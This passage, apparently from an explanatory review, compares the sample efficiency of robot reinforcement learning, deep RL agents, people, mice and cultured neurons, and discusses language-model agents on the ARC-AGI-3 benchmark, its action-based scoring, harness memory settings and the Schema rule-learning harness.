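Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, kept a similar model fixed and trained only a small network that adjusts its movements. They focused practice on the few seconds that decide success, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises several other systems, including HIL-SERL, for making reinforcement learning master the whole task. Xu and colleagues needed 400 to 1,000 episodes per task, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, after 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. Success on the screw task rose from 20 to 65 per cent, and the robot completed the decisive part of some tasks three times as fast.

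*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest results. A pre-trained model proposes eight short sequences of movements, a small network slightly changes each one, and a value network picks the best of the 16 original and changed sequences. A robot trained only to imitate 10 to 40 demonstrations per task succeeded in about 20 of 30 attempts. After an average of 19 minutes of practice, it succeeded in all 30 attempts at each of eight tasks, including potting a pool ball and putting a flower in a bottle.

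| System | Tasks | Practice on the real robot | Demonstrations per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt (2018) | grasping unfamiliar objects | 608,000 grasps by 7 arms, mostly over four months | none, but a hand-written starting policy | 96% |
| Four-legged robot (2022) | walking | under 20,000 steps, 20 minutes | none | walked on every surface tested |
| HIL-SERL (2024) | 12 assembly and handling tasks | 1 to 2.5 hours each, 6 for the timing belt | usually 20 to 30, plus corrections | 100 of 100 |
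| RL Token (2026) | 4 precise fastening and insertion tasks | 400 to 1,000 episodes, 15 minutes to 5 hours | 1 to 10 hours | from 20% to 65% on the screw task |
| EXPO-FT (2026) | 8 handling tasks | 14 to 35 minutes | 10 to 40, plus corrections | 30 of 30 |

The practice times are not directly comparable because HIL-SERL's hours include resets and computation, while the figures for RL Token and EXPO-FT count only the time the robot was acting. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, five minutes of data on the decisive phase took about 40 minutes to collect. If EXPO-FT had the same overhead, its 19 minutes would take about two and a half hours, no faster than HIL-SERL. A robot that succeeds 30 times in a row could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent, which would be far too high for a factory.

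Large models add their own delay because they take longer to choose each action, and the physical world keeps changing in the meantime. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) proposes including this delay in training so that the policy learns to act despite it. *VLRLA* (2026) tries to avoid retraining by using in-context learning. Its model receives a record of earlier attempts and their rewards, and performs better on real tasks without any change to its weights.

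### What the learning algorithm contributed

Luo and colleagues tested how much of HIL-SERL's success depended on human guidance. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it always flipped the object in the pan, inserted the memory module 48 per cent of the time, and never assembled a car dashboard. Such tasks resemble the combination lock, and human guidance brings the robot close enough to success for it to start learning.

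Guidance alone was not sufficient either. The researchers also trained policies purely by imitation, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections for most tasks. These policies succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. The algorithm therefore accounted for roughly half the successes and cut the time per attempt by about 44 per cent, given that people had already solved the exploration problem.

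Xu and colleagues' robot learned behaviour that it could not have copied from human demonstrations. After training, half of its insertions of an Ethernet plug were faster than every demonstration. When the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it into place, which none of the demonstrators had done.

The contribution of pre-training is harder to determine. In the Ethernet task, replacing the large model's internal representation with that of an ordinary image-recognition network halved the number of successes per unit of time. Removing the rule that kept the robot's movements close to the model's proposals hurt performance even more. Yet Dong and colleagues reached 30 out of 30 without a pre-trained model, and also without corrections, though more slowly. They tested these changes on only one or two of their eight tasks, and none of their comparisons removed the demonstrations. The evidence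 suggests that pre-training reduces the practice needed for such tasks, but it does not show that robots could learn harder tasks without it.

People also supplied the rewards. For a task where the robot scoops sweets into a container, Dong and colleagues wrote a program that finds the sweets by colour and checks that they have left the scoop over the right spot. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a person judged every attempt and decided when the small network should take over. Human help is still standard in the newest work. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which is meant to make better use of corrections, still begins each of its five tasks with 20 successful demonstrations.

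Whether the pre-training counts toward the training time for a task depends on how widely its developers can reuse it. If 20,000 hours of demonstrations were divided among a thousand tasks, each task's share would be 20 hours, about sixty times the practice that EXPO-FT needed. The share would fall to little more than a minute if the hours were divided among a million robots or tasks.

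## Experiments comparing machines with people and animals

Experimenters cannot remove the experience that adults bring to a new video game, but they can measure how quickly people improve, hide the cues that past experience helps them interpret, and start an agent with similar assumptions. Researchers have suggested four main causes of fast human learning: prior knowledge of objects, causal models of how things affect one another, exploration directed at what is still unknown, and instruction from other people. The experiments only partly separate these causes, and most give either the people or the machines an advantage that is not reflected in the headline ratio of their learning speeds.

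### The first minutes of a game

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recorded how 127 people played Atari games from the first minute. Each person spent at least 15 minutes on one of four games that was new to them, knowing only which keys to use. People outscored a fully trained double DQN, an improved version of DQN, in two of the games and scored lower than it in the other two.

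The players did better than chance within a minute. In all four games, they needed only a few minutes to pass the scores that double DQN reaches after 46 and 115 hours of play. In three games, they reached the level of DeepMind's professional tester within the 15 minutes.

These results slightly overstate the novices' performance relative to the tester's, because the researchers plotted each person's best score so far, while the tester's benchmark is an average over about 20 games. Tsividis and colleagues also call the comparison with 46 and 115 hours unfair, since people start with a working visual system and the network has to learn one. Agents have also improved since then. If people need 15 minutes to match the tester in a typical game, DQN's 926 hours are 3,700 times as long. In the 12 games where BBF beats the tester, its 111 minutes are only about seven times as long.

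In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked how much experience an agent needs to match 100 seconds of human play. In their system, a language model writes small browser games that both people and agents can play. Twenty people played eight of these games, with instructions only about the controls. At least one of two standard algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, reached the human average in six of the eight games. This took 1 million steps in a copy of Flappy Bird and 81 million in a running and jumping game called coinrun.

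If the games ran at 60 frames per second, 100 seconds is 6,000 steps, so the agents needed about 170 times as much experience as the people in the first case and 13,500 times as much in the second. But at the average speeds that Truong and colleagues measured for PlayTrain on a machine with four data-centre graphics processors, a million steps of PPO take about 15 seconds, so the Flappy Bird agent would catch up with the people in less time than they spent playing. The 81 million steps of IMPALA would take about four minutes.

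The human average includes each person's clumsy first attempts, so it is easy to beat. But several of the games are copies of famous ones, and some participants had probably played the originals.

### Hiding familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on recognising what they see. They began with a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to a princess and avoids fire. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs. (An input is probably one frame, since 50 a second is too fast for key presses.) Another 40 played the same game with unfamiliar textures in place of the recognisable pictures, and needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. An agent rewarded for reaching states it could not predict needed about 4 million inputs for either version. Changing the pictures cut the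 human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door without touching spikes or an enemy. A different group of 120 people played each version. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
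| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures that look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins that kill | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the background textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 |
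| All the visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. But knowing what a key is for mattered less than the more general assumptions that anything standing out from the background is worth visiting and that things that look alike behave alike. Infants also acquire these assumptions before learning to recognise particular objects. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to only about three minutes.

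To check whether hiding the cues had simply made the screen harder to process, Dubey and colleagues ran the self-rewarding agent on the same changes in a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Its learning time did not change significantly when they hid the meaning of objects, added decoys or disguised the platforms, but it roughly doubled when similar things no longer looked similar. They attribute the increase to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same visual filters across the whole screen and so has a built-in assumption about similarity.

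This experiment isolates prior knowledge as a cause of fast human learning more clearly than any other. It also suggests that visual knowledge is only part of the explanation. Removing all visual cues slowed players elevenfold, but they still used only about 60,000 inputs, at roughly 3,000 a minute. The agent needed 4 million, more than sixty times as many, for a much smaller game. The true slowdown was probably larger, because many people gave up even after the researchers more than doubled the pay. The players also still knew how gravity and arrow keys work, and that a game has a goal.

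The Atari study seems to contradict part of this. When Tsividis and colleagues blurred the animals in the game Frostbite, 63 people averaged 417 points in their first episode, compared with 356 for 71 people who saw the normal picture, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the water, ice floes and igloos were still recognisable in the blurred version, and knowing about birds is little help in Frostbite, where a bird can push a person along. Familiar meanings help when the designer has made objects behave as they look, as in the game with the key and the door.

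Prior knowledge can also make people explore too little. In another test by Dubey and colleagues, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, walked straight to the princess and ended the game. They missed hidden rewards elsewhere, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Agents that search for the rules

Another approach is to build the suspected causes into an agent and see whether it learns like a person. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent that represents a game as a short program. The program specifies what kinds of object exist and how they move, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses. After each event, EMPA raises the probability of the programs that would have produced it. It plans its next moves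 by simulating the game with the most probable program. When it has not yet learned how two kinds of object interact, it plans moves to bring them into contact.

With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible programs, but about 125 informative yes-or-no answers would single out one of them. There are also only 45 pairs of different kinds to bring together. EMPA assumes that a given contact always has the same effect and that all objects of a kind behave alike, so after one fatal touch of a yellow square, it avoids every yellow square. Each observation tests all the candidate programs at once, as in supervised learning.

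The researchers compared EMPA with people and deep agents on 90 games of four to six levels. Twenty people played each game. To remove familiar meanings, the screen showed only coloured squares, with the colours shuffled between players. The score rewards both the number of levels won and the speed of winning them:

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A person who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. An agent that wins two of the five in a million steps scores 0.0000008. The person's score is about 6,000 times as high, although the person won only 2,500 times as many levels per step.

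EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people in about two-thirds of them. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, people and EMPA typically solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and had not solved the other three after a million.

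The largest ratios arise partly because people usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, when the deep agents, double DQN and Rainbow, are still choosing their moves at random. Tsividis and colleagues say that neither agent was designed to learn as quickly as possible and that they do not treat either as a serious account of human learning. Counting the player's actions also favours people. The games kept moving when a person pressed nothing, so time spent watching a dangerous creature apparently did not add to the person's total.

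EMPA had larger advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, so it did not have to learn to identify objects in an image. Its candidate programs were written in a subset of the language that defines the games. Its success shows that a few hundred steps are enough for a learner whose assumptions fit the environment this closely. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether the approach works when the fit is worse.

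The clearest evidence about causes comes from removing parts of EMPA. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with mostly random moves and kept everything else, it failed to win a single level about as often as double DQN did, which shows that directed exploration is a cause of EMPA's speed. The evidence for people is indirect. People divided their time among useful, harmless and dangerous objects much as EMPA did, and they touched deadly objects only a few times, while double DQN touched them hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them.

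*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) tested people and a similar program-learning model on ten games of the same type. The median participant finished all four levels within ten lives in nine of the games, and the model did so in all ten games. Double DQN finished no levels. This result is weak evidence of what Double DQN could eventually learn, because such an agent is still moving mostly at random when its ten lives run out. None of the studies described here tested a sample-efficient agent such as BBF.

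A version of the model that knew the true rules from the start won most of the games within its first life. The ordinary model therefore spent most of its other lives finding out the rules. General knowledge was no substitute for this. An agent based on the language model Llama 3.1, which had read a large part of the web, won no level in seven of the ten games and never more than one in the others. (The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 also uses human play on unfamiliar games as its yardstick, but with stronger pre-trained models.)

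People learned in different ways. In a game where the player must discover which objects combine into new ones, a quarter of people tested combinations systematically and did as well as the model, while 40 per cent solved fewer than two levels. In another game, which requires fast planning to protect allies, the median person solved no levels and the model solved all four. No experiment has isolated the role of causal models in human learning, because researchers cannot stop people from inferring causes. The idea that people use such models is supported by the finding that agents built around them learn at a human pace and explore in similar ways.

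### Instruction and demonstration

The effect of instruction is easier to isolate, because experimenters can give it to some people and withhold it from others. Tsividis and colleagues had 72 people read Frostbite's original manual before playing, and showed another 72 an 86-second video of a fairly good player. In their first episode, the readers averaged 1,848 points and the viewers 1,144, while people who had neither averaged 356. Players without help needed about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. A manual contains no moves to copy, so the readers' success suggests that people use such information to build a model of the game.

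In the study by Colas and colleagues, players wrote advice for the next player, which cut the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25. The program-learning model received the same messages and used a language model to estimate how likely someone who believed a given set of rules would be to write them. Its attempts fell from 2.5 to 1.25. In four of the games, people and models warned about a danger died 37 to 67 per cent less often. When the advice wrongly described harmless green blocks as dangerous, both the person and the model that received it avoided the blocks completely for three episodes.

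Advice helped people very little in games that depend on quick reactions, where they had to practise. But advice can accumulate from player to player. When each of ten model players had only two lives and left a message for the next, later players did better than the first in every game that the first had not already mastered, although there were occasional setbacks in two games. Comparing an uninstructed agent with a person who has read even a short manual therefore leaves out the experience that the person gained from other players.

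### Mice in a labyrinth

Animals receive no written instructions, and researchers can control more of their earlier experience. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze with 63 forks and 64 dead ends, and left the mouse alone for a night. For ten thirsty mice, one dead end supplied a drop of water and then stayed dry for 90 seconds. All ten found it within 33 minutes. After about ten drops, they had learned to navigate to it efficiently, which takes six correct choices among three directions and would happen by chance once in 729 attempts on average.

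Six three-way choices contain about 9.5 bits of information, or roughly one bit per reward. In common laboratory tasks, a mouse has to learn which of two responses a signal calls for. Learning this one bit takes many weeks and thousands of trials. The researchers therefore claim that their mice learned a thousand times faster.

The claim compares mice only with other mice, and it counts rewards, which are far fewer than the decisions a mouse makes. Rosenberg and colleagues report about 2,000 navigation decisions per hour in the maze. Because of the 90-second pauses, ten rewards take at least 13 minutes, so a mouse could make several hundred decisions between the first drop and the tenth, besides those it made before finding any water. The result also doesn't show that mice learn faster than all algorithms, because the maze is small and has no randomness. An agent that could tell the forks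 apart and remember them could walk every corridor in both directions in 252 steps, and it would need to find the water only once. The mice had the harder task of working out where they were in a dark maze built to look symmetrical. They were not just following scent marks, since three of four experienced mice went straight to the water after the researchers had rotated the maze by 180 degrees.

The mice explored efficiently. On average, they found half the dead ends after about 83 visits to dead ends, compared with about 139 for a simulated random walker and 32 for a perfect explorer. Mice that got no water reward in the maze were just as efficient. A simulated walker given a few of the mice's turning habits, such as going forward instead of back and alternating left and right, reached 87 per cent of their efficiency. These habits differed so little between mice that they are probably innate.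 But the mice also learned from single experiences. On their first deep trip into the maze, most of them ran straight home from a dead end, often by a different route from the one they had taken in.

Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), from the same group, studied mice in a rearrangeable three-dimensional labyrinth for their preprint *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*. Their modelling suggests that mice learn much of what they need before the first reward, by building a model of the maze. This resembles the reward-free exploration that theorists have studied for small environments. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the brain regions researchers usually credit with rapid learning, could still do the task. They learned it later than normal mice, mainly because they explored less efficiently.

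Mice learn some mazes slowly. *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance* describes 14 mice that took between 3 and 18 days to settle on the best route through a maze with several correct routes and many dead ends. Those that explored more at the start needed fewer days, which fits the idea that exploration speeds up learning, though a correlation cannot prove it. Researchers sometimes give mice relevant experience beforehand, as in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, where eight mice learned in a small maze that a cue meant a reward before moving on to four larger ones. Evolution may also partly explain fast learning. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice learned the shortest way to shelter while exploring, before anything had threatened them, and did not have to learn which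 route was worth taking.

An animal's learning speed thus depends heavily on how well the task suits it. A mouse pressing levers in response to arbitrary signals resembles a person playing Dubey and colleagues' game with every visual cue hidden.

### Trials or elapsed time

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found that mice learned more from each trial when trials were further apart, so trials can't be counted as if each produced about the same amount of learning. The mice were learning that a short tone signals a drop of sugar water. One group heard the tone about once a minute and another about once every ten minutes, both for an hour a day. The first group took 94 trials on average to show that they had learned, and the second took 8.8. Two other groups, with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, took 176 and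 16.7 trials respectively.

Multiplying the trials by the gaps gives between 84 and 94 minutes for all four groups. Across this range of gaps, the mice took about the same total time to learn, even with nine out of ten rewards removed. The researchers found the same pattern when they used shocks instead of sugar water, and in the release of dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses in learning about rewards. In the standard account, dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, much like the error that updates an agent's value function, and every trial brings another update. Burke and colleagues propose instead that each reward makes the animal look back at what came before it, and that the animal learns more from each reward when rewards are rare.

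A sample-efficiency ratio based on this task could therefore vary twentyfold if only the timing changed. The 90-second pauses probably do not fully explain why the labyrinth mice learned so quickly. If the same rule applied to them, learning a single association with rewards 90 seconds apart would take about 60 rewards, but they learned a route with six turns after about ten.

### Cultured neurons playing Pong

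*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and Habibollahi, 2024) compared DishBrain with the standard algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C, giving each the same amount of time with a simplified game of Pong. DishBrain connects neurons grown in a dish to the game through an array of electrodes. The neuron cultures learned faster than the algorithms and did better on various measures of play.

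Cells in a dish have no earlier experience of balls or screens, so this comparison avoids the common objection that living learners benefit from prior knowledge. The cells' advantage must come from their own properties or from how the researchers connected them to the game. The researchers also tried several kinds of input for the algorithms, so the need to learn to interpret images does not fully explain the result.

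The choice of algorithms weakens this comparison, however. Khajehnejad and colleagues call the three algorithms state of the art, but engineers mostly use them where a simulator can supply millions of steps. With only the experience that arrives in real time, they may still play almost at random, and beating them shows only that the cultures improved sooner. A stronger test would give EfficientZero or BBF, both already available, the same minutes of play and the same simple input as the neurons.

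## Tests of pre-trained agents in unfamiliar games

The deep agents in most of those comparisons started with random weights, while the people had decades of experience. Another kind of test compares people with an extensively trained agent on games new to both. In one such test in September 2026, a language model needed, on average, fewer than half as many actions per level as the typical person who finished.

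### How slow training produces a fast learner

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Suppose each task is a corridor with eight doors and a prize behind one of them. The prize stays behind the same door for ten episodes, and the agent may open one door per episode. Then a new task begins, with the prize behind a different door.

An agent that remembers nothing between episodes wins 1.25 prizes per task on average, whichever door it prefers. An agent with a memory can try a new door in each episode until it finds the prize and then return to that door, which wins 6.5 on average. The outer loop adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over all ten episodes, averaged over thousands of tasks. Because the prize moves from task to task, the weights come to encode a habit of systematic search, and the agent stores the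 prize's position in the current task in memory. After training, the agent can find the prize in a new corridor within eight episodes even with its weights frozen, which is called in-context learning.

RL² ("RL-squared"), which researchers at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, described in 2016, gives its network the previous action and reward along with each new observation. The network keeps its memory when an episode ends and clears it only when the task changes. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) applied the same idea on a much larger scale, training on an enormous range of automatically generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Throughout training, a program selected tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. In new tasks built from the same elements, the agent experimented, used what it learned and improved within a handful of attempts, about as fast as human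 players.

The inner loop is fast only when new tasks resemble the training tasks. An agent trained on the corridors might never find a prize that appeared only after it had opened two doors in the right order. The outer loop gives the agent the assumptions that the lower bounds require.

Pre-training a language model is a similar process with a far wider range of tasks. Every document has its own names, style and argument, and a model that learns these from the first page predicts the second page better. Trained models can therefore infer a new rule from a few examples in their context, the text they can process at one time. But the Llama 3.1 agent's failures in Colas and colleagues' study showed that breadth alone didn't make them good at games.

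### New games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games that the non-profit built to test how quickly an agent adapts. The foundation published 25 of them in March 2026 and keeps 110 hidden, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The public games are deliberately easier, and the hidden ones mostly use different mechanics.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. Nothing moves between actions, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned.

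ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out letters, digits, pictures of familiar things such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". A player can rely only on general assumptions: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. General knowledge of this kind mattered more to the players in Dubey and colleagues' study than knowledge of particular things.

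The developers simulated up to a million random steps per game to rule out success by random play, which is common in older games. They rejected any non-tutorial level that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

To set the human standard, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they completed. A typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans solve 100 per cent of the games therefore does not mean that the average person solved them all.

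### Scoring by the number of actions

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes, including those it spends finding out the rules. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as its baseline (the third of five, for example). The agent's credit for the level is

credit = (baseline actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

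An agent that takes twice the human number of actions earns a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many would earn 1 per cent. (The paper's printed equation applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but its text gives 115 per cent as the maximum.)

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Suppose an agent plays a five-level game. It matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and never completes level 4. Its score is

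(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 2.25 / 15 = 15%

A second limit stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the early ones. An agent that completes three of five levels can't score more than 6/15, or 40 per cent. The final result is the average over all games.

To save money, the testers stop a run once the agent has used five times as many actions on a level as a human. An agent that needs six times as many gets no credit for that level. A score near zero could therefore come from an agent that learns slowly, such as DQN, or from one that never improves.

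### From half a per cent to 99.9 per cent

When the benchmark came out, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. An agent would score about the same by clearing only the first level, at human speed, in one six-level game out of ten. The previous summer, a small network trained by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen had won a preview competition, scoring 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It searched widely and relied on chance to find a winning combination of actions.

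*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects the official results that followed. The table shows some of them, all from the 55 hidden games that the foundation uses for commercial models.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score on the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | August | 2.1% |
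| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions with it than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as people do. The foundation had expected that a model able to finish the games would still need many more.

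Even 62.7 per cent may be higher than most people would score. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The average was this low because testers who gave up got nothing for the remaining levels, and squaring lowered the scores of those who started slowly. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI gave that estimate alongside results for the easier public games.

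### What the two harnesses let the model remember

A harness is the software that passes each screen to the model and each chosen action back to the game. The standard harness is the same for every developer's model and provides no tools. Its instructions tell the model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. One screen takes 4,096 characters, so the record could hold roughly 40 screens, while many games take people several hundred actions.

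OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from one action to the next and, when the record grew too long, summarised it instead of losing the beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn.

ARC Prize has since added a second official harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses these memory features as the developer designed them. The effect on GPT-6 Astra was large at every level of reasoning effort:

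| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score (rounded cost) | Provider Adapter: score (rounded cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

With its memory intact, the model did better with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort on the standard harness, and it cost less. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely reported comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for Sol, used a different harness for each model. TNW had also printed that comparison. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

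Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* say the record score depends on heavy prompt optimisation. This criticism seems misplaced, because ARC Prize describes the adapter as preserving the model's memory and containing no advice about the games. The critics also say that rival developers have no access to the proprietary harness, which is a good reason to compare companies on the standard harness.

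The adapter's figure is the more informative of the two about sample efficiency, because the standard harness partly erased the agent's memory at each step, while the human testers kept theirs. An RL²-type agent that lost all its memory at every step could not learn within a task, however good its training.

The foundation had a stronger case against harnesses written for particular games. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest. The strategies built into these harnesses helped only in games they happened to suit. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

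### Writing down the rules as a program

Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, gives a language model a different kind of memory by having it write a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. The idea goes back to EMPA, but Schema's model has to identify what counts as an object without being told, and it writes ordinary code.

The model, whose weights stay fixed throughout, starts by trying single actions and drafting rules to explain what happened. The harness then replays the entire history of the game through the program and reports every screen the program gets wrong, and the model revises the rules until the mistakes are gone. To choose its next moves, the model can search for a winning sequence inside the program, which uses no actions in the real game, or look for a situation that would test a doubtful rule. When the model plays the sequence,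 the harness compares each new screen with the prediction and stops at the first difference.

On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 per cent with Schema, compared with 58.7 per cent in Claude Code, a standard programming environment where it could already run code and keep notes. With Schema, it completed all 183 levels using 57 per cent as many actions as the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 62.3 to 96.7 per cent.

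To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten longest games.

| Version of Schema | Score on ten games |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying the history | 62.3% |
| Without planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| Without checking predictions during play | 52.4% |

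One game explains the last row. The player refuels at stations that disappear after a single use, but the model's 43-action plan wrongly treated them as permanent. A station vanished on the first action, but without the check, the model played the other 42 actions, returned to the missing station and ran out of energy. Planning made a similar difference in another level, where a model whose rules had passed every test still took 233 actions by working out the route by hand, while the complete system took 65.

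The ranking of the parts is less certain than it appears in the table. The complete system with the same model averaged 84.8 per cent on the same ten games in the main results, 12 points more than in this comparison. Chance or the limit of 2,000 actions per game may explain the gap, which is larger than the effect of leaving out the replay.

Scores on the public games also deserve some caution, because anyone can study those games. The foundation keeps such scores off its official leaderboard. Several other harnesses have done equally well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 100 per cent for Tycho, which also has a model build and test a program of the game. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in another harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16 per cent.

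### Could the models have prepared for the test?

A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The hidden games would then be new to the model only in their details. The foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or design. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned the benchmark.

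In January 2026, two months before the new games came out, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues argued in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI systems' reasoning works only in fields that their training data cover well. They say people don't have this limit. Results since then cast some doubt on that view, but a high score on one family of games can't refute it, since nobody outside a company knows exactly what its models were trained on.

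Success on games in another format would be better evidence, and Zeng and colleagues provide some with DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules published in August 2026. In one level, the player submits strings of the letters a to d, learns whether each is acceptable, and then takes a quiz, losing a life for each mistake. GPT-6 Astra, using Schema, first guessed that acceptable strings end in "a". After a few counterexamples, it tried "start and end in a", and then "more a's than b's", which was correct. It used twelve queries and answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

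Astra also did well on DiG-bench without Schema, winning an average of 18 of the 21 public games at maximum effort. Schema raised this average to 20.3. It helped far more at lower effort, raising the average from 8.7 games to 19.3. The benchmark appeared four months after the cut-off date of Astra's training data, and it uses strings of characters instead of the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-3. So Astra can learn new rules outside that format, although both benchmarks consist of puzzles with exact rules designed for players to discover.

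A third test, MazeBench, has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems, and the player has to discover how lifts, bridges and other devices work. With Schema, Astra collected 33 gems in 27,819 actions. The 50 best human players on the public leaderboard had a median of 29 gems and used 65,876 actions on average, but the three leaders had 80 gems each. Early on, Astra worked out that a player on ice slides until something stops it. Nearly 25,000 actions later, the model had summarised its record more than 20 times, but the rule was still in its program, and it planned a 38-action route through a new ice maze without a mistake.

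### What the action count leaves out

The benchmark measures experience by counting actions, so it doesn't count the thousands of words a model can write, or the plans it can simulate in code, before each move. The human testers had no scratch pad or code to run, and were limited to about 20 minutes per game. They earned a bonus for finishing, so they had more reason to press keys quickly than to save moves. When a game waits for the player, counting actions favours whoever thinks longest, whereas it favoured people in Tsividis and colleagues' games.

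On MazeBench, Astra used fewer than half as many actions as the leading human players did on average, but it took nearly as long, at 36 hours compared with their average of 37.2. Astra resembles the hypothetical agent that stops to plan between episodes.

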